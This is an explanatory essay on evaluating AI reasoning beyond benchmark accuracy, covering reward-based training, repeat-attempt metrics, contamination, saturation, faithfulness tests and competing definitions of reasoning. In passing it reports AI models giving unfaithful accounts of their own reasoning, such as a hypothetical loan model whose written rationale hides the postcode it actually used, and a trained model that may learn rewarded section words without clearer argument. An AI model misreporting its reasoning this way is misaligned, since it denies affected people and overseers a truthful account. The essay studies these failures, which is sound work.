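# Evaluating Reasoning in AI Systems Beyond Accuracy

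## What does accuracy on a fixed benchmark measure, and what does it hide?

In artificial intelligence, reasoning usually means drawing conclusions from available information, such as working through a math problem or working out what a set of rules implies. The systems researchers now test most are language models, programs that learn from very large collections of text to predict what comes next. Developers compare these models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, and mostly report a single number, the share of questions a model answers correctly.

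*Beyond Accuracy*, a survey by Mondorf and Plank (2024), was an early objection to relying on "shallow accuracy metrics". It distinguished reasoning performance (how often or how efficiently a system reaches the right conclusion) from reasoning behaviour (how the system gets there). Mondorf and Plank also concluded that language models rely on surface patterns in their training data. That conclusion was based on models that are now old, such as GPT-3 and GPT-4, but the objection to accuracy metrics does not depend on it.

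### Reasoning models and their training

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate work before it answers. Researchers call this work the reasoning trace, or the chain of thought. The Chinese company DeepSeek printed part of one in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its model had to find the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x, where a is greater than 1. The model squared both sides twice and reached a fourth-degree equation. Then it broke off with "Wait, wait. Wait." and went back to the original equation. A second look was a good idea because squaring can create false solutions. The fourth-degree equation has four real solutions, and only one of them satisfies the original.

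DeepSeek used outcome-based training, also known as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards only a checkable final result. It did not teach the model to double back like this. For each training question, the model wrote 16 responses. A program compared each final answer with the correct one (or, for programming tasks, ran the code against test cases) and assigned a reward, with a second reward for putting the reasoning and the answer in the required format. The training algorithm then subtracted the group's average reward from each response's reward and divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right, a right answer earns 1, and the format reward is the same for all. Each correct response then scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58, and the algorithm makes text like the correct responses more probable and text like the wrong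 ones less probable. If all 16 are right, or all 16 are wrong, the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from comparing the responses.

During training, accuracy on a hard high-school mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and the responses grew much longer. But the reward placed no constraint on the reasoning. For the equation above, a response would receive the same reward whether it discarded the three false solutions for a good reason or by luck.

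### From one question to a score

The contest was the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), which has 15 questions, each with a whole number from 0 to 999 as its answer. The median human contestant gets between four and six right. Vals AI's *AIME*, a results page from a company that tests language models, describes a typical way of turning the exam into a benchmark. The tester instructs the model to reason step by step and put its final answer in a box. A program extracts the boxed answer and compares it with the reference answer, which the benchmark's makers consider correct.

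Other benchmarks are multiple-choice. GPQA Diamond consists of 198 graduate-level science questions that expert validators answered correctly but at most one in three non-experts did. In a sample question on Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* page, two quantum states have lifetimes of 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ seconds, and the test-taker must choose the energy difference that would let a physicist tell them apart clearly. The options are 10⁻⁴, 10⁻⁸, 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻¹¹ electronvolts. The energy of a short-lived state is uncertain by roughly Planck's reduced constant divided by the lifetime, which is a little under 10⁻⁶ electronvolts for the shorter-lived state. The correct answer is 10⁻⁴ because it is the only option larger than that uncertainty.

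When answers are more complicated, a judge model, a language model that grades another system's output, can check whether they match. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes such a judge for research-level mathematics that agreed with the true label on 99.65% of responses. So matching answers is no longer the weak point. The measure's limitation is that it checks only the final answer and none of the steps before it, which is why it is also called final-answer accuracy.

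A model normally picks its words with some randomness, so the same question can get a right answer on one attempt and a wrong one on the next. Let x stand for a problem, and let p(x) be the probability that a given system's final answer to x is correct on a single attempt. For a benchmark of N problems,

accuracy = (p(x₁) + p(x₂) + … + p(x_N)) / N.

A published score is an estimate of this average. Because Vals AI used only sixty AIME questions, it ran every model eight times on each and averaged the results to reduce noise.

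Average accuracy hides whether a system solves the same problems every time. Suppose system A always solves one half of the problems and never solves the other half, while system B has a 50% chance of solving each problem on any attempt. Both have an expected score of 50%. With eight independent attempts at every problem, A would still solve only half of them, while B would be expected to solve more than 99% at least once.

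| System | p(x) | Accuracy | Problems with at least one success in eight | Problems with eight successes in eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 on half of the problems, 0 on the rest | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| B | 0.5 on every problem | 50% | 99.6% | 0.4% |

B has a 1 in 256 chance, or (1/2)⁸, of failing a given problem eight times in a row, and the same chance of solving it eight times in a row. Researchers call the probability of at least one success in k attempts pass@k, and the probability of k successes in k attempts pass^k. The accuracy score doesn't help users choose between A and B. B is much better for someone who can easily check answers, because it will solve almost any problem within a few tries. But someone who can find out which problems A handles would do better to choose A and use it only on those.

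Real systems fall somewhere between A and B, and where they fall can depend on the difficulty of the problem. DeepSeek's score rose from 77.9% to 86.7% when the most common of 16 answers counted as the model's answer. Voting would not help a system like A, so the model must have been solving at least some problems only part of the time. Epoch AI, a research group, tested OpenAI's GPT-5 on contest problems that the group rated 6 or 7 for difficulty. The model scored above 67% and solved every problem at least once in four attempts. On two problems rated 8 and 9, Google's publicly available Deep Think model failed ten times out of ten. GPT-5 could solve the problems it was given, but not reliably, while Deep Think seems to lack the ability to solve the two harder ones. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) makes a similar distinction between poor performance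 and performance that looks adequate but is unstable.

### Right answers without the intended reasoning

Even a complete table of p(x) for every problem would record only how often the model's answers match the answer key. A model can reach a matching answer in ways the benchmark's makers did not intend.

A model can answer a benchmark question correctly from memory. Language models learn from public text, and many benchmarks are public, so the training data may contain test questions or close relatives of them. This is called contamination. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tested for it by cutting questions short. Given the first 60% of a question from MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest exactly in 54.6% of cases. Given only the first 80%, it reached the correct answer 63.8% of the time.

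This test is crude. A model can sometimes predict the end of a mathematics problem from its beginning, and *How Much Is Left Matters* (2026) found, across seven models, that the rate of apparent memorisation falls steeply as the number of missing words grows. A signal specific to Qwen2.5 still remained after calibration against other model families. The test can also miss memorisation. Models that DeepSeek made by further training the heavily flagged Qwen models showed almost no such recall, so a low recall rate is weak evidence that the training data was clean.

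Changing a benchmark's questions is another way to check for contamination. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) found signs that two mathematics benchmarks, MATH and GSM8K, were partly in the training data of four small models. The signs disappeared on a version of GSM8K that kept the wording and redefined only the arithmetic operators. In a milder form of contamination, the model has seen many questions of the same type but never the question itself. In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) imagine two models, one that has seen three school-mathematics questions of a certain style and one that has seen 10,000. The first may have to work out the next question, while the second can rely more on a practised routine.

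Memory probably explains a minority of a typical benchmark score, at least for strong models. *From Small to Large* (2026) hid the questions of several medical benchmarks and showed models only the answer choices. The best models rebuilt about a quarter of the hidden questions. But for every model, most questions (55.9% to 71.0%) were ones it answered correctly but could not rebuild. A model may still have been trained on a question it cannot rebuild, but results in mathematics also suggest a limited role for memory. Dekoninck and colleagues write new questions every month from recent papers, and models have almost always scored about as well on questions newer than the model as on older ones.

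A shortcut is a feature of a question that correlates with the right answer but is unrelated to the ability being tested. In the quantum question above, someone who knows no physics might notice that clearly distinguishing two things requires a big difference and pick the largest number listed, which is the correct option. The standard historical example is Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. The psychologist Oscar Pfungst showed in 1907 that the horse had been reading people's faces, since it failed whenever the questioner did not know the answer or was out of sight.

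How much guessing raises accuracy depends on the answer format. On four-option questions, a system that knows 70% of the answers and guesses blindly on the rest will average 77.5%. On AIME, which has a thousand possible answers per question, blind guessing adds almost nothing.

A model can also reach the right answer through errors that cancel. For example, a model asked how many minutes pass between 9:40 and 11:15 might count 30 minutes from 9:40 to 10:00 (there are 20) and 65 from 10:00 to 11:15 (there are 75), then add them to get the correct total of 95. A scorer that checks only the final answer would give full marks.

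Examples of models being right for the wrong reason are more common than counts of how often it happens. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell gives such a count in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, the written version of a 2025 lecture. Her group gave three reasoning models puzzles that show a few grids of coloured squares changing according to a hidden rule. The models had to state the rule and apply it to a new grid. When they produced the correct grid, they stated the intended rule about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. In one case, OpenAI's o3 stated a rule that did not fit the examples but happened to give the right grid. The figures show how often models were right for the wrong reason only if the models used the rules they stated. Mitchell's evidence that they did is that the rules nearly always matched the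 grids the models produced, including the wrong ones.

### Benchmarks near their ceiling

Accuracy now hardly separates the best systems on the best-known reasoning benchmarks. In April 2026, the top model on Vals AI's AIME list scored 98.13%, and eleven others scored above 95%. In September 2026, the top seventeen models on GPQA Diamond scored between 92.4% and 95.5%, a difference of six questions out of 198. If those questions are treated as a random sample, the margin of error on the difference between two such scores is about 4.7 percentage points, which is larger than the 3.1-point gap between first and seventeenth place. Vals AI has stopped running both benchmarks on new models.

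Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when it can no longer reliably separate the top models and their scores are close to the highest observed. Their index divides the score gap between the first and fifth models by the standard error of that gap to get R, then computes exp(−R²), so a value near 1 means the top five are indistinguishable. Of 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of 0.7 or more, which they class as high or very high saturation.

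That count depends heavily on how the index adjusts for benchmark size. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating, the index treats a test of n questions as if it had only √n. The GPQA list above scores about 0.97 under this formula, but only about 0.64, a moderate score, when all 198 questions are counted in full. When Akhtar and colleagues counted every question across their whole set, the order of the benchmarks held up well, but only 18.3% of them stayed in the same class. They also report that keeping test questions private gives no protection against saturation, though their sample had only four private benchmarks. The best-supported pattern is that older and smaller benchmarks saturate more.

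If a benchmark has construct validity, meaning that it measures the ability its makers claim it does, saturation may simply mean that many models have mastered the task. But when scores are near the ceiling, small defects in the test start to decide the ranking. Nwadike and colleagues point to audits in which correcting faulty answer keys changed models' accuracy scores and even their order. How refusals are scored can also affect results more than any difference in ability. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond when another Claude model answered the questions it declined. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a 2026 article from DeepLearning.AI, reports a score of 55.56% if those refusals count as failures.

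The usual remedy is a harder benchmark, and some still leave room for improvement. The same model's 53% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult academic questions, was a record in June 2026. But scores on hard benchmarks rise quickly. In early 2026 Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and within months Claude Fable 5 had reached 88%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. Dekoninck and colleagues have retired their competition benchmarks, and in August 2026 they had to make even their research-level questions harder. The best score on the current set has risen from a little under 20% to 80.6% in a year. New questions separate the systems' scores again for a while, but the score is still an average of p(x), and A and B would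 tie on any set of questions, however hard.

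## What do people want reasoning for, and what does each aim require?

Which of two AI systems is better depends on what the user needs. People want AI reasoning for at least four purposes: to get correct results, to get results they can trust and contest, to handle problems unlike those in training, and to discover solutions nobody has found yet. A system can serve one purpose well and another badly, so two systems with the same accuracy score can differ in how well they serve a given purpose.

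The field is divided on what matters most. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) surveyed 475 people, two-thirds of them academics, for a report on the future of AI research. Just over half answered the questions on reasoning, including one about the properties a process needs to count as reasoning. Among them, 72.5% chose the ability to provide explanations, 44.7% agreed that reasoning involves search, and 37.4% required guaranteed correctness. AAAI attributes the low figure for guarantees to the recent focus on generative AI.

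Holger Hoos, who co-chaired the report's chapter on reasoning, asked a more practical question about how deep and reliable reasoning must be for a given important task (quoted in Lawrence and Maasch, 2025, *Beyond Reasoning Zombies*). He and his co-chair, Subbarao Kambhampati, discussed guarantees again in a video panel, along with why AI should not imitate human reasoning (introduced in Smith, 2026, *AAAI presidential panel*). One reason, according to the AAAI report, is that people find it hard to reason with guarantees, so it makes sense to build machines that compensate for that weakness.

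### Correct results

Engineers who verify computer chips need a design to work for every input, including those they never tried, so they use software that applies formal rules of logic. The AAAI panel distinguishes this kind of reasoning, whose rules guarantee the conclusion if the premises are true, from reasoning that is merely plausible. A language model's own text is plausible reasoning, however good it is.

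Suppose a hospital uses a language model to calculate doses of a fictional drug. The rule is 15 mg per kilogram of body weight, with a ceiling of 500 mg per dose. A child who weighs 18 kg needs 18 × 15 = 270 mg. A model that never applies the ceiling will get this dose right, along with the dose for every other patient up to 33.3 kg. If 97 of the 100 patients in a test are below that weight, the model scores 97%. But it will overdose every heavier patient, and someone who weighs 60 kg will get 900 mg instead of 500 mg. The score also counts a misplaced decimal point the same as an error in the last digit.

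Step validity means that each step follows from the premises and the earlier steps. The model that forgets the ceiling fails this test because its conclusion does not follow from the full prescribing rule. Soundness also requires true premises. If a nurse records the child's weight as 40 pounds and the model reads it as 40 kg, every later step can be valid and the dose will still be 500 mg, almost twice what the child needs. A checker that only repeats the arithmetic would approve it. The hospital would have to check the premise too, for example by comparing the weight with the child's age.

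Researchers in automated reasoning have long studied what a checker can guarantee. *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* (Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues, 2025) names soundness, completeness and tractability as examples. For a set of premises T and a statement φ, T ⊢ φ means that the system can derive φ from T by its rules, and T ⊨ φ means that φ is true in every possible situation where all of T is true.

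- **Soundness:** if T ⊢ φ, then T ⊨ φ. The system never derives anything that does not follow.
- **Completeness:** if T ⊨ φ, then T ⊢ φ. The system can derive everything that does follow.
- **Tractability:** the time needed grows manageably with the size of the problem, usually meaning no faster than some fixed power of it.

Soundness here is a property of a whole system of rules. It does not make the premises true, so a sound system can still produce an unsound argument if someone gives it the wrong weight.

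For the hospital, a sound checker never approves a dose that breaks the rules, given the patient's record, and a complete one approves every dose the rules allow. A checker that rejects every dose is sound, so soundness alone is not enough. The checker must also be tractable, or the answer may not arrive before the patient needs the drug. Thirty yes-or-no conditions have 2³⁰ combinations, more than a billion, and each further condition doubles the number. Good solvers avoid trying most of them, but every known general method can take exponentially long on the worst cases.

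One solution is to restrict what the rules can express. If every rule has the form "if these facts hold, then so does this one", a program can work through them in time proportional to their total length. Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, describe the opposite extreme, a logic that can express anything people can say in English. Drawing conclusions in such a logic is normally much too slow, but they argue that Cyc, a hand-built knowledge base that Lenat started in 1984, has ways around this trade-off between expressiveness and speed.

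Even a system built for formal deduction may lack these guarantees. *The Topological Dual of a Dataset* (2026) points out that nobody has formally proved the soundness of the deduction engine in AlphaGeometry, Google DeepMind's system for olympiad geometry problems. The engine may still be sound, but its users have to rely on testing and inspection for evidence that it is.

Researchers differ on whether a model must itself reason validly or whether checking its output is enough. Lawrence and Maasch argue that any field in which conclusions must match reality needs guarantees of a valid process, and they give medicine and policing as examples of fields where validity matters. *Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support Using Meta-Predicates and Domain-Specific Languages* (2026) emphasizes verifying the output. It suggests, tentatively, that human experts often construct their reasons after the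 fact too, and it proposes formal constraints that a decision rule must satisfy before deployment, whether a person or a model wrote it. For the drug dose, this second view seems right, because a sound checker supplies the valid process that the model may lack. But the hospital has such a checker only because someone could write down in advance which doses are permissible.

### Results that people can trust and contest

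A bank might be satisfied with a model that accurately predicts which borrowers will repay, but a rejected applicant and the official who hears the appeal want to know the reason for the rejection. Verifying the output is not enough for them, because the applicant is contesting the grounds for the decision.

Suppose a model rejects a loan application and writes that debt payments take up 45% of the applicant's income, above a limit of 40%, but the deciding factor was the applicant's postcode. The applicant pays off an existing loan, which lowers the figure to 35%, then applies again and is rejected again. If postcodes predict default, the model could still be highly accurate. But its reasoning trace lacks faithfulness, the degree to which a trace reflects what produced the answer.

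A model with the same score can have other problems that the score doesn't show. It might accept a borderline application one day and reject an identical one the next. It might also state 95% confidence in a group of cases where it is right 70% of the time, so the bank never sends those cases to a human. The bank needs consistency and calibration (stated confidence that matches how often the model is right) as well as faithful traces.

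Nwadike and colleagues suggest testing faithfulness by changing a step that ought to matter and checking whether the answer changes as it should. A tester could resubmit the loan application with only the debt figure changed, then with only the postcode changed. If the postcode change reverses the decision and the debt change does not, the written explanation is wrong.

In *ReFIne*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2025) define trustworthy reasoning by properties like these. They require interpretability (a clear trace that people can follow and check), faithfulness, and reliability, meaning the model assesses its own derivation and gives a well-calibrated confidence in the answer. They trained three small models to restate the problem, list the facts, make a plan, work through it, and finish with a confidence score from 0 to 10. The reward for confidence was 1 − (p − y)², where p is the score divided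 by 10 and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This formula favors accurate confidence, so a model that is right 70% of the time gets an average reward of 0.79 if it always gives a score of 7, but only 0.70 if it always gives 10.

To test faithfulness, Sun and colleagues added a hint to each problem that gave an answer and attributed it to an authoritative professor. They then looked at the problems the model got wrong without the hint and right with it. On AIME problems, their largest model mentioned the hint in 96% of these cases, compared with 66% for a model trained on the same amount of data without the special format. On GPQA Diamond the difference was smaller, 86% against 82%. Accuracy scores barely distinguished the two kinds of model.

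The evidence on interpretability is weaker. A judge model, rather than people, decided which traces were easier to read. The training also rewarded a model for using the words "understanding", "facts" and "plan" in its reasoning, and Sun and colleagues then counted references to those sections as a sign of interpretability. A model could learn to use the words without making its argument any clearer.

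Other sources define trustworthiness differently. In the AAAI report, a factual system makes no false statements, and a trustworthy one must also be understandable, robust and respectful of human values. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses truthfulness, safety, robustness, fairness and privacy, and puts faithfulness under truthfulness. Underline's tutorial *Trustworthy Machine Reasoning with Foundation Models* uses capability, safety, robustness and explainability. In the AAAI survey, 59% of respondents called trustworthiness ill-defined.

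In the loan case, a model that openly wrote "I rejected this application because of the postcode", with well-calibrated confidence, could meet all three of Sun and colleagues' conditions and still discriminate unfairly. Under Wang and colleagues' definition, that discrimination would make it less trustworthy. But their list is so broad that the official hearing the appeal would learn very little from a single score for trustworthiness. Some AAAI respondents similarly said that a system is trustworthy only for a particular domain and purpose. It seems better to test a named property, such as faithfulness or fairness.

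Trustworthiness, however defined, does not automatically improve with accuracy. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) reports that reasoning models often do better than ordinary language models on multi-step problems but worse on at least one measure of trustworthiness. Wang and colleagues' survey also found that leading reasoning models are often at least as vulnerable as other models in safety, robustness and privacy.

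### Problems unlike those in training

Someone who buys a tax assistant wants it to keep working when the tax law changes. Suppose people pay nothing on the first 10,000 of income and 20% on the rest, so a person who earns 30,000 owes 4,000. If a new law raises the tax-free amount to 12,000, that person owes 3,600. An assistant that has learned from thousands of old returns may go on answering 4,000, yet it will score as well as ever if its developer tests it on last year's returns. Even a test on new returns can overstate how well the assistant applies the new law, because people who earn less than 10,000 owe nothing under either law, and including more of them raises its score.

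Generalisation, the ability to handle new problems, depends on what changes. Stating the taxpayer's income as "2,500 a month" instead of "30,000 a year" changes only the wording. Giving the taxpayer eleven employers instead of one makes the problem larger, and the new tax-free amount changes a rule.

Bhatt (2025), in *Necessary-But-Not-Sufficient Benchmarks*, includes one kind of generalisation in the definition of reasoning. A system reasons about a class of problems only if it produces a correct solution from any logically equivalent representation of a problem. This condition covers the monthly salary but not the new law, which creates a different problem with a different answer. An assistant could therefore meet the condition perfectly and still be useless after a reform.

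Chaudhri and colleagues list income tax among the tasks where explicit rules work better than learning from data. If a program stores the tax-free amount as a number, a programmer can replace 10,000 with 12,000 and every later calculation will use it. But somebody has to notice the new law and make the change, and the program can't interpret a question its makers did not foresee. A language model can read the new law in its instructions, but it may fall back on the old pattern, so evaluators need to test whether it follows the text. They can do this by inventing a law that no training data contains, say a tax-free amount of 13,700 and a rate of 23%. The person earning 30,000 would then owe 3,749, a figure the assistant could hardly have memorised.

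A change in the law also affects answers that the assistant has already given. Lenat and Marcus list sixteen abilities they want in a trustworthy AI, including defeasibility, the ability to revise earlier beliefs and answers when new information arrives. They add that in critical applications, the system may need to tell people that it is retracting an earlier answer. A benchmark of separate questions doesn't test this. Its developers would need to ask about a tax bill, introduce the new law, and see whether the assistant corrects itself.

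### Solutions that nobody has yet

Chemists looking for a new catalyst and mathematicians working on an open problem have no known answer to check their results against. AI systems are already useful for this kind of exploration. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports that an OpenAI reasoning model solved a famous open research problem in one shot in May 2026. Mathematicians can check a proposed proof by reading it or running it through a program, but chemists usually have to make the proposed catalyst and measure what it does.

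Nwadike and colleagues describe reasoning as a search, in which each step depends on what the system has found so far and the search stops when some condition holds. For the catalyst, the condition might be that the reaction runs at least twice as fast as it does now. The system needs varied candidates and a way to tell when one meets the condition.

Variety can matter more than the quality of the average candidate. Suppose each candidate has a 1% chance of working. If a system proposes 100 candidates from unrelated chemical families, and their outcomes are independent, the probability that at least one works is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If it proposes 100 near-copies that all work or all fail together, the probability stays at 1%, even though the expected share of successful candidates is the same.

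Accuracy is even more misleading as a measure of whether the system can recognise success. Suppose 10 of 1,000 candidates work, and a model has to pick out the promising ones before the chemist makes any. A model that rejects all 1,000 is 99% accurate but finds none that work. A model that accepts all 10 good candidates and 5% of the rest is only about 95% accurate, but it leaves the chemist with around 60 substances to test, including every one that works.

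The chemist can also tolerate guesses that would be unacceptable in a hospital. Lawrence and Maasch distinguish choosing a step, which may involve creativity or even chance, from carrying it out, which must be exact. The chemist can test a strange idea for a catalyst with an experiment, and sometimes the idea works. Such guesses are acceptable only if the final measurement is reliable, because nothing else in the search would catch a mistake.

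### From aims to tests

The table shows what a tester would add to an accuracy score for each aim.

| Aim | Requirement | Measure | Test procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness (drug dose) | Valid steps, true premises and a sound checker | Share of steps and results that pass the check, with dangerous errors counted separately | Recompute results or check proofs; include rare cases, such as patients above the dose ceiling |
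| Trustworthiness (loan appeal) | Faithful traces, honest confidence and stable decisions | How often traces disclose the deciding factor; gap between confidence and success rate; agreement across repeats | Change one factor at a time, plant hints and resubmit identical cases |
| Generalisation (new tax law) | A procedure that survives changes of wording, size or rule | Loss of accuracy between the original problems and the changed ones | Pair each problem with reworded, larger and changed-rule versions |
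| Exploration (catalyst) | Varied search and a reliable way to recognise success | Number of distinct successes for a given number of attempts or cost | Set problems with no known answer and verify candidates by proof, simulation or experiment |

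## Must a test of reasoning look at the process as well as the answer?

A rejected loan applicant needs to know how the model reached its decision, while a hospital with a sound dose checker can do without that knowledge. Researchers also disagree about a more general question, whether correct answers can ever show that a system reasons. Lawrence and Maasch argue that they cannot:

1. Reasoning is a process of applying rules exactly.
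2. A system can reach correct answers without that process, for example by memorising, guessing or using shortcuts.
3. So correct answers are not enough to show that reasoning took place.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and a model can get right answers without the intended reasoning, as happens when benchmark questions appear in its training data or when its errors cancel out. The definition of reasoning is easier to dispute. Someone who takes reasoning to mean strong performance on hard problems will reject that definition, and the argument with it.

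### Exact rule application

Lawrence and Maasch describe a reasoner at step t by its state, S_t = ⟨B_t, E_t, R_t⟩. B_t is what the system believes, E_t is the evidence it has received, and R_t is the set of rules it can apply. A rule is a function that takes beliefs and evidence and returns new beliefs, though some rules change the rule set instead. Rules can be formulas, theorems, laws or policies, and a system may learn them from data.

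In the hospital example, the evidence might be a weight of 40 kg. The multiplication rule produces the belief that the dose is 600 mg, and the ceiling rule lowers it to 500 mg. A step is valid if it comes from applying a rule in R_t to the contents of the state. A valid step is sound if the beliefs, evidence and rules are also true by some outside standard.

This definition of validity is stricter than requiring each step to follow from the earlier ones. A model might write both lines of the dose calculation correctly because it recalled the same example from training. A reader would find nothing wrong, but the steps would not be valid in Lawrence and Maasch's sense, because the model never applied the rules. Nobody can establish this kind of validity from the written text alone.

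Lawrence and Maasch use the term "reasoning zombie" for a system that produces reasoning-like output without the mechanism for valid steps. The name comes from a philosophical thought experiment about a being that behaves like a conscious person but has no inner experience. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) illustrates such output with a model that reads "smoke" and writes "fire" because the two words often occur together in its training data.

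A perfect reasoning zombie would behave like a real reasoner in all circumstances, and Lawrence and Maasch regard it as purely theoretical. They think imperfect zombies already exist and that testers can often tell them from real reasoners. They do not try to settle whether today's reasoning models are imperfect zombies.

### A lookup table, a random prover and a person who slips

Suppose a program adds two numbers from 0 to 99 by looking up their sum in a table of all 10,000 pairs. It applies one rule exactly, "return the entry for this pair", so it meets the definition of valid reasoning. Lawrence and Maasch accept cases like this. They say a program that answers "4" to every question meets their standard vacuously. So does one that always adds the word that most often followed the previous word in its training text, even if the result is false.

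The verdict changes if the rules are those of column addition, because the table never carries a digit. An evaluator therefore has to name the rules before deciding whether the program is a reasoner or a zombie. The same is true of language models. Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, describes a model as a mapping from the preceding text to probabilities for what comes next, and presents this as support for the claim that models match patterns rather than genuinely reason. Under Lawrence and Maasch's definition, a system that applies such a mapping exactly is reasoning validly about probabilities of words, but that doesn't make it a valid reasoner about arithmetic.

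Lawrence and Maasch say that a theorem prover that picks at random from the permitted rules of logic follows a valid process, because validity does not depend on how a system selects its rules. But if every step offers ten permitted moves and a proof needs six particular moves in order, six random moves will produce it one time in a million. The prover would score close to zero on a timed benchmark without ever making an invalid step. A low score therefore does not prove that a system cannot reason, and a valid process may be useless in practice.

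The definition is hardest to apply to a careful person who sometimes slips, such as someone who forgets to carry a digit once in every 200 steps. Lawrence and Maasch require exact execution every time, "not sometimes". They make no claims about human reasoning, but this person would fail under a strict reading of their definition. It seems more sensible to apply the definition to single steps and say that 99.5% of the person's steps are valid. If the slips are independent, the person has about a 90% chance of completing 20 steps without a slip and about a 37% chance of completing 200.

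A language model could make invalid steps as often as a person doing a sum. We would need to know more about the errors to say that the person is reasoning and the model only appears to be. The person knows the rule and will probably recognise the mistake when checking the sum. The model's errors might be slips of the same kind, or it might never have learned the rule.

### Reasoning as search

Nwadike and colleagues describe reasoning as a search and place more weight on how a system chooses its steps than on whether it executes them exactly. Formally, a system starts from an input x, computes s₁ = f₁(x), then s₂ = f₂(s₁), and so on, choosing each new function based on the previous result. It stops at the first state s_k that passes a test for reaching the goal, H(x, s_k) = 1.

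Some researchers separate reasoning from memorisation, which reproduces a known text almost word for word, and from what they call comprehension, which relies on learned associations. They discuss a multiple-choice question about where Sammy might go if he wants to be where the people are. The association between "people" and "populated areas" is enough to answer it.

Some simple cases can count as reasoning under one definition but not the other. Converting Fahrenheit to Celsius always takes the same two operations, so it can be reasoning under Lawrence and Maasch's definition but not under the search definition of Nwadike and colleagues. The addition table also fails the search definition, since every lookup takes one step. The person who forgets to carry a digit meets the search definition, because the steps do not have to be exact. Lawrence and Maasch object that search can help a system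 reason but is not itself reasoning. They quote Herbert Simon, a pioneer of AI, who associated search with discovery and reasoning with proof.

Nwadike and colleagues also argue from the structure of language models. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token takes one forward pass, a single run through the network's layers. The number of layers is fixed, so a longer problem does not get more sequential steps per pass. Suppose a question lists a series of swaps among five cups and asks for the final arrangement. Complexity theorists do not expect a network of fixed depth to solve this in one pass for arbitrarily long lists. But if the model writes down the arrangement after each swap, it only has to work out one swap at a time, however long the list is. In an idealised setting, a model that writes t tokens can carry out any computation of t steps.

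Nwadike and colleagues conclude that evaluators should examine the written steps. But the argument also makes correct answers stronger evidence of reasoning. Five cups have 120 possible arrangements, so a model that solves ten long, newly generated lists is almost certainly not guessing. If a single pass could not have done the work, the model must have spread the computation over many tokens. However, those tokens may not describe the computation accurately. Quanta Magazine reports a study in which removing half the written steps barely reduced performance.

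### A test by contradiction

Another view of reasoning comes from the dialectical tradition associated with the philosopher Hegel, in which an antithesis contradicts a thesis and a synthesis resolves the conflict. *Evaluating LLM Reasoning Beyond Correctness and CoT* (Abbasloo, 2025) turned this view into SIEV, a test procedure from Microsoft Research. One copy of a model answers a question, a second copy criticises the answer, and the first then updates its answer.

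Abbasloo ran 21 models through the procedure. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5-chat had similar ordinary accuracy before the criticism, at 97.1% and 96.4%, but after it o3 fell to 93.6% and GPT-5-chat to 56.2%.

The difference between the models may not lie in their reasoning. The final score still measures accuracy, but after the model has been put under pressure. Abbasloo instructs the critic to challenge the answer "no matter what", even if it is right, and then tells the first copy to "update your answer", so a model can lose points simply by being too willing to comply.

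SIEV also calculates a combined score by multiplying the final accuracy by 0.7 + 0.3 × OC, where OC is the share of questions on which the critic's answer differs from the original. GPT-5-nano had higher final accuracy than GPT-5 (84.4% against 82.0%) but a lower combined score (63.0 against 77.5), because its critic disagreed on only 15.5% of the questions. Both models' original answers were right about 95% of the time, so a critic that often disagrees must mostly be proposing wrong answers. Abbasloo acknowledges that OC does not measure the quality of the objections.

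The choice of critic also matters. When other models wrote the criticism, GPT-5's final accuracy rose by 5.4 to 14 points. SIEV is useful for testing whether a model keeps a right answer when it is criticized, but it reveals little about how the model found that answer.

### Correctness on every input

György, Lattimore and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Statistical Learning*, trace the trouble to the goal of training. Statistical learning looks for model parameters θ that make the average loss small over some distribution μ of examples:

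L_μ(θ) = E[ℓ(Z, θ)],

where Z is a random example from μ and the loss ℓ is, for instance, 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. György and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, argue that deduction leaves no room for errors. They propose exact learning as the goal, which means minimising the loss on the worst possible input. If every input x has one correct answer y(x), that loss is

L*(θ) = sup_x ℓ((x, y(x)), θ).

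A single wrong answer anywhere makes L* equal to 1.

György and colleagues give an example in which a learner can be right on almost every random input without having learned the correct rule. The learner sees pairs of numbers and has to work out whether the rule is "the left number is greater than the right" or "the left number is greater than or equal to the right". The rules differ only when the numbers are equal, which happens in one of every 1,048,576 (2²⁰) random pairs of 20-bit numbers on average. A learner that settles on the wrong rule will be right on more than 99.9999% of random pairs but wrong on every equal pair. Their theorem implies that a learner that sees fewer than about 524,000 random examples has at least a 25% chance of failing to identify one of the two rules.

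Values that exactly equal a threshold are common in real cases, even if they are rare among random numbers. If a benefit is open to people aged 18 or over, many people will apply on their eighteenth birthday, and a system that has learned "over 18" rather than "18 or over" will reject them all.

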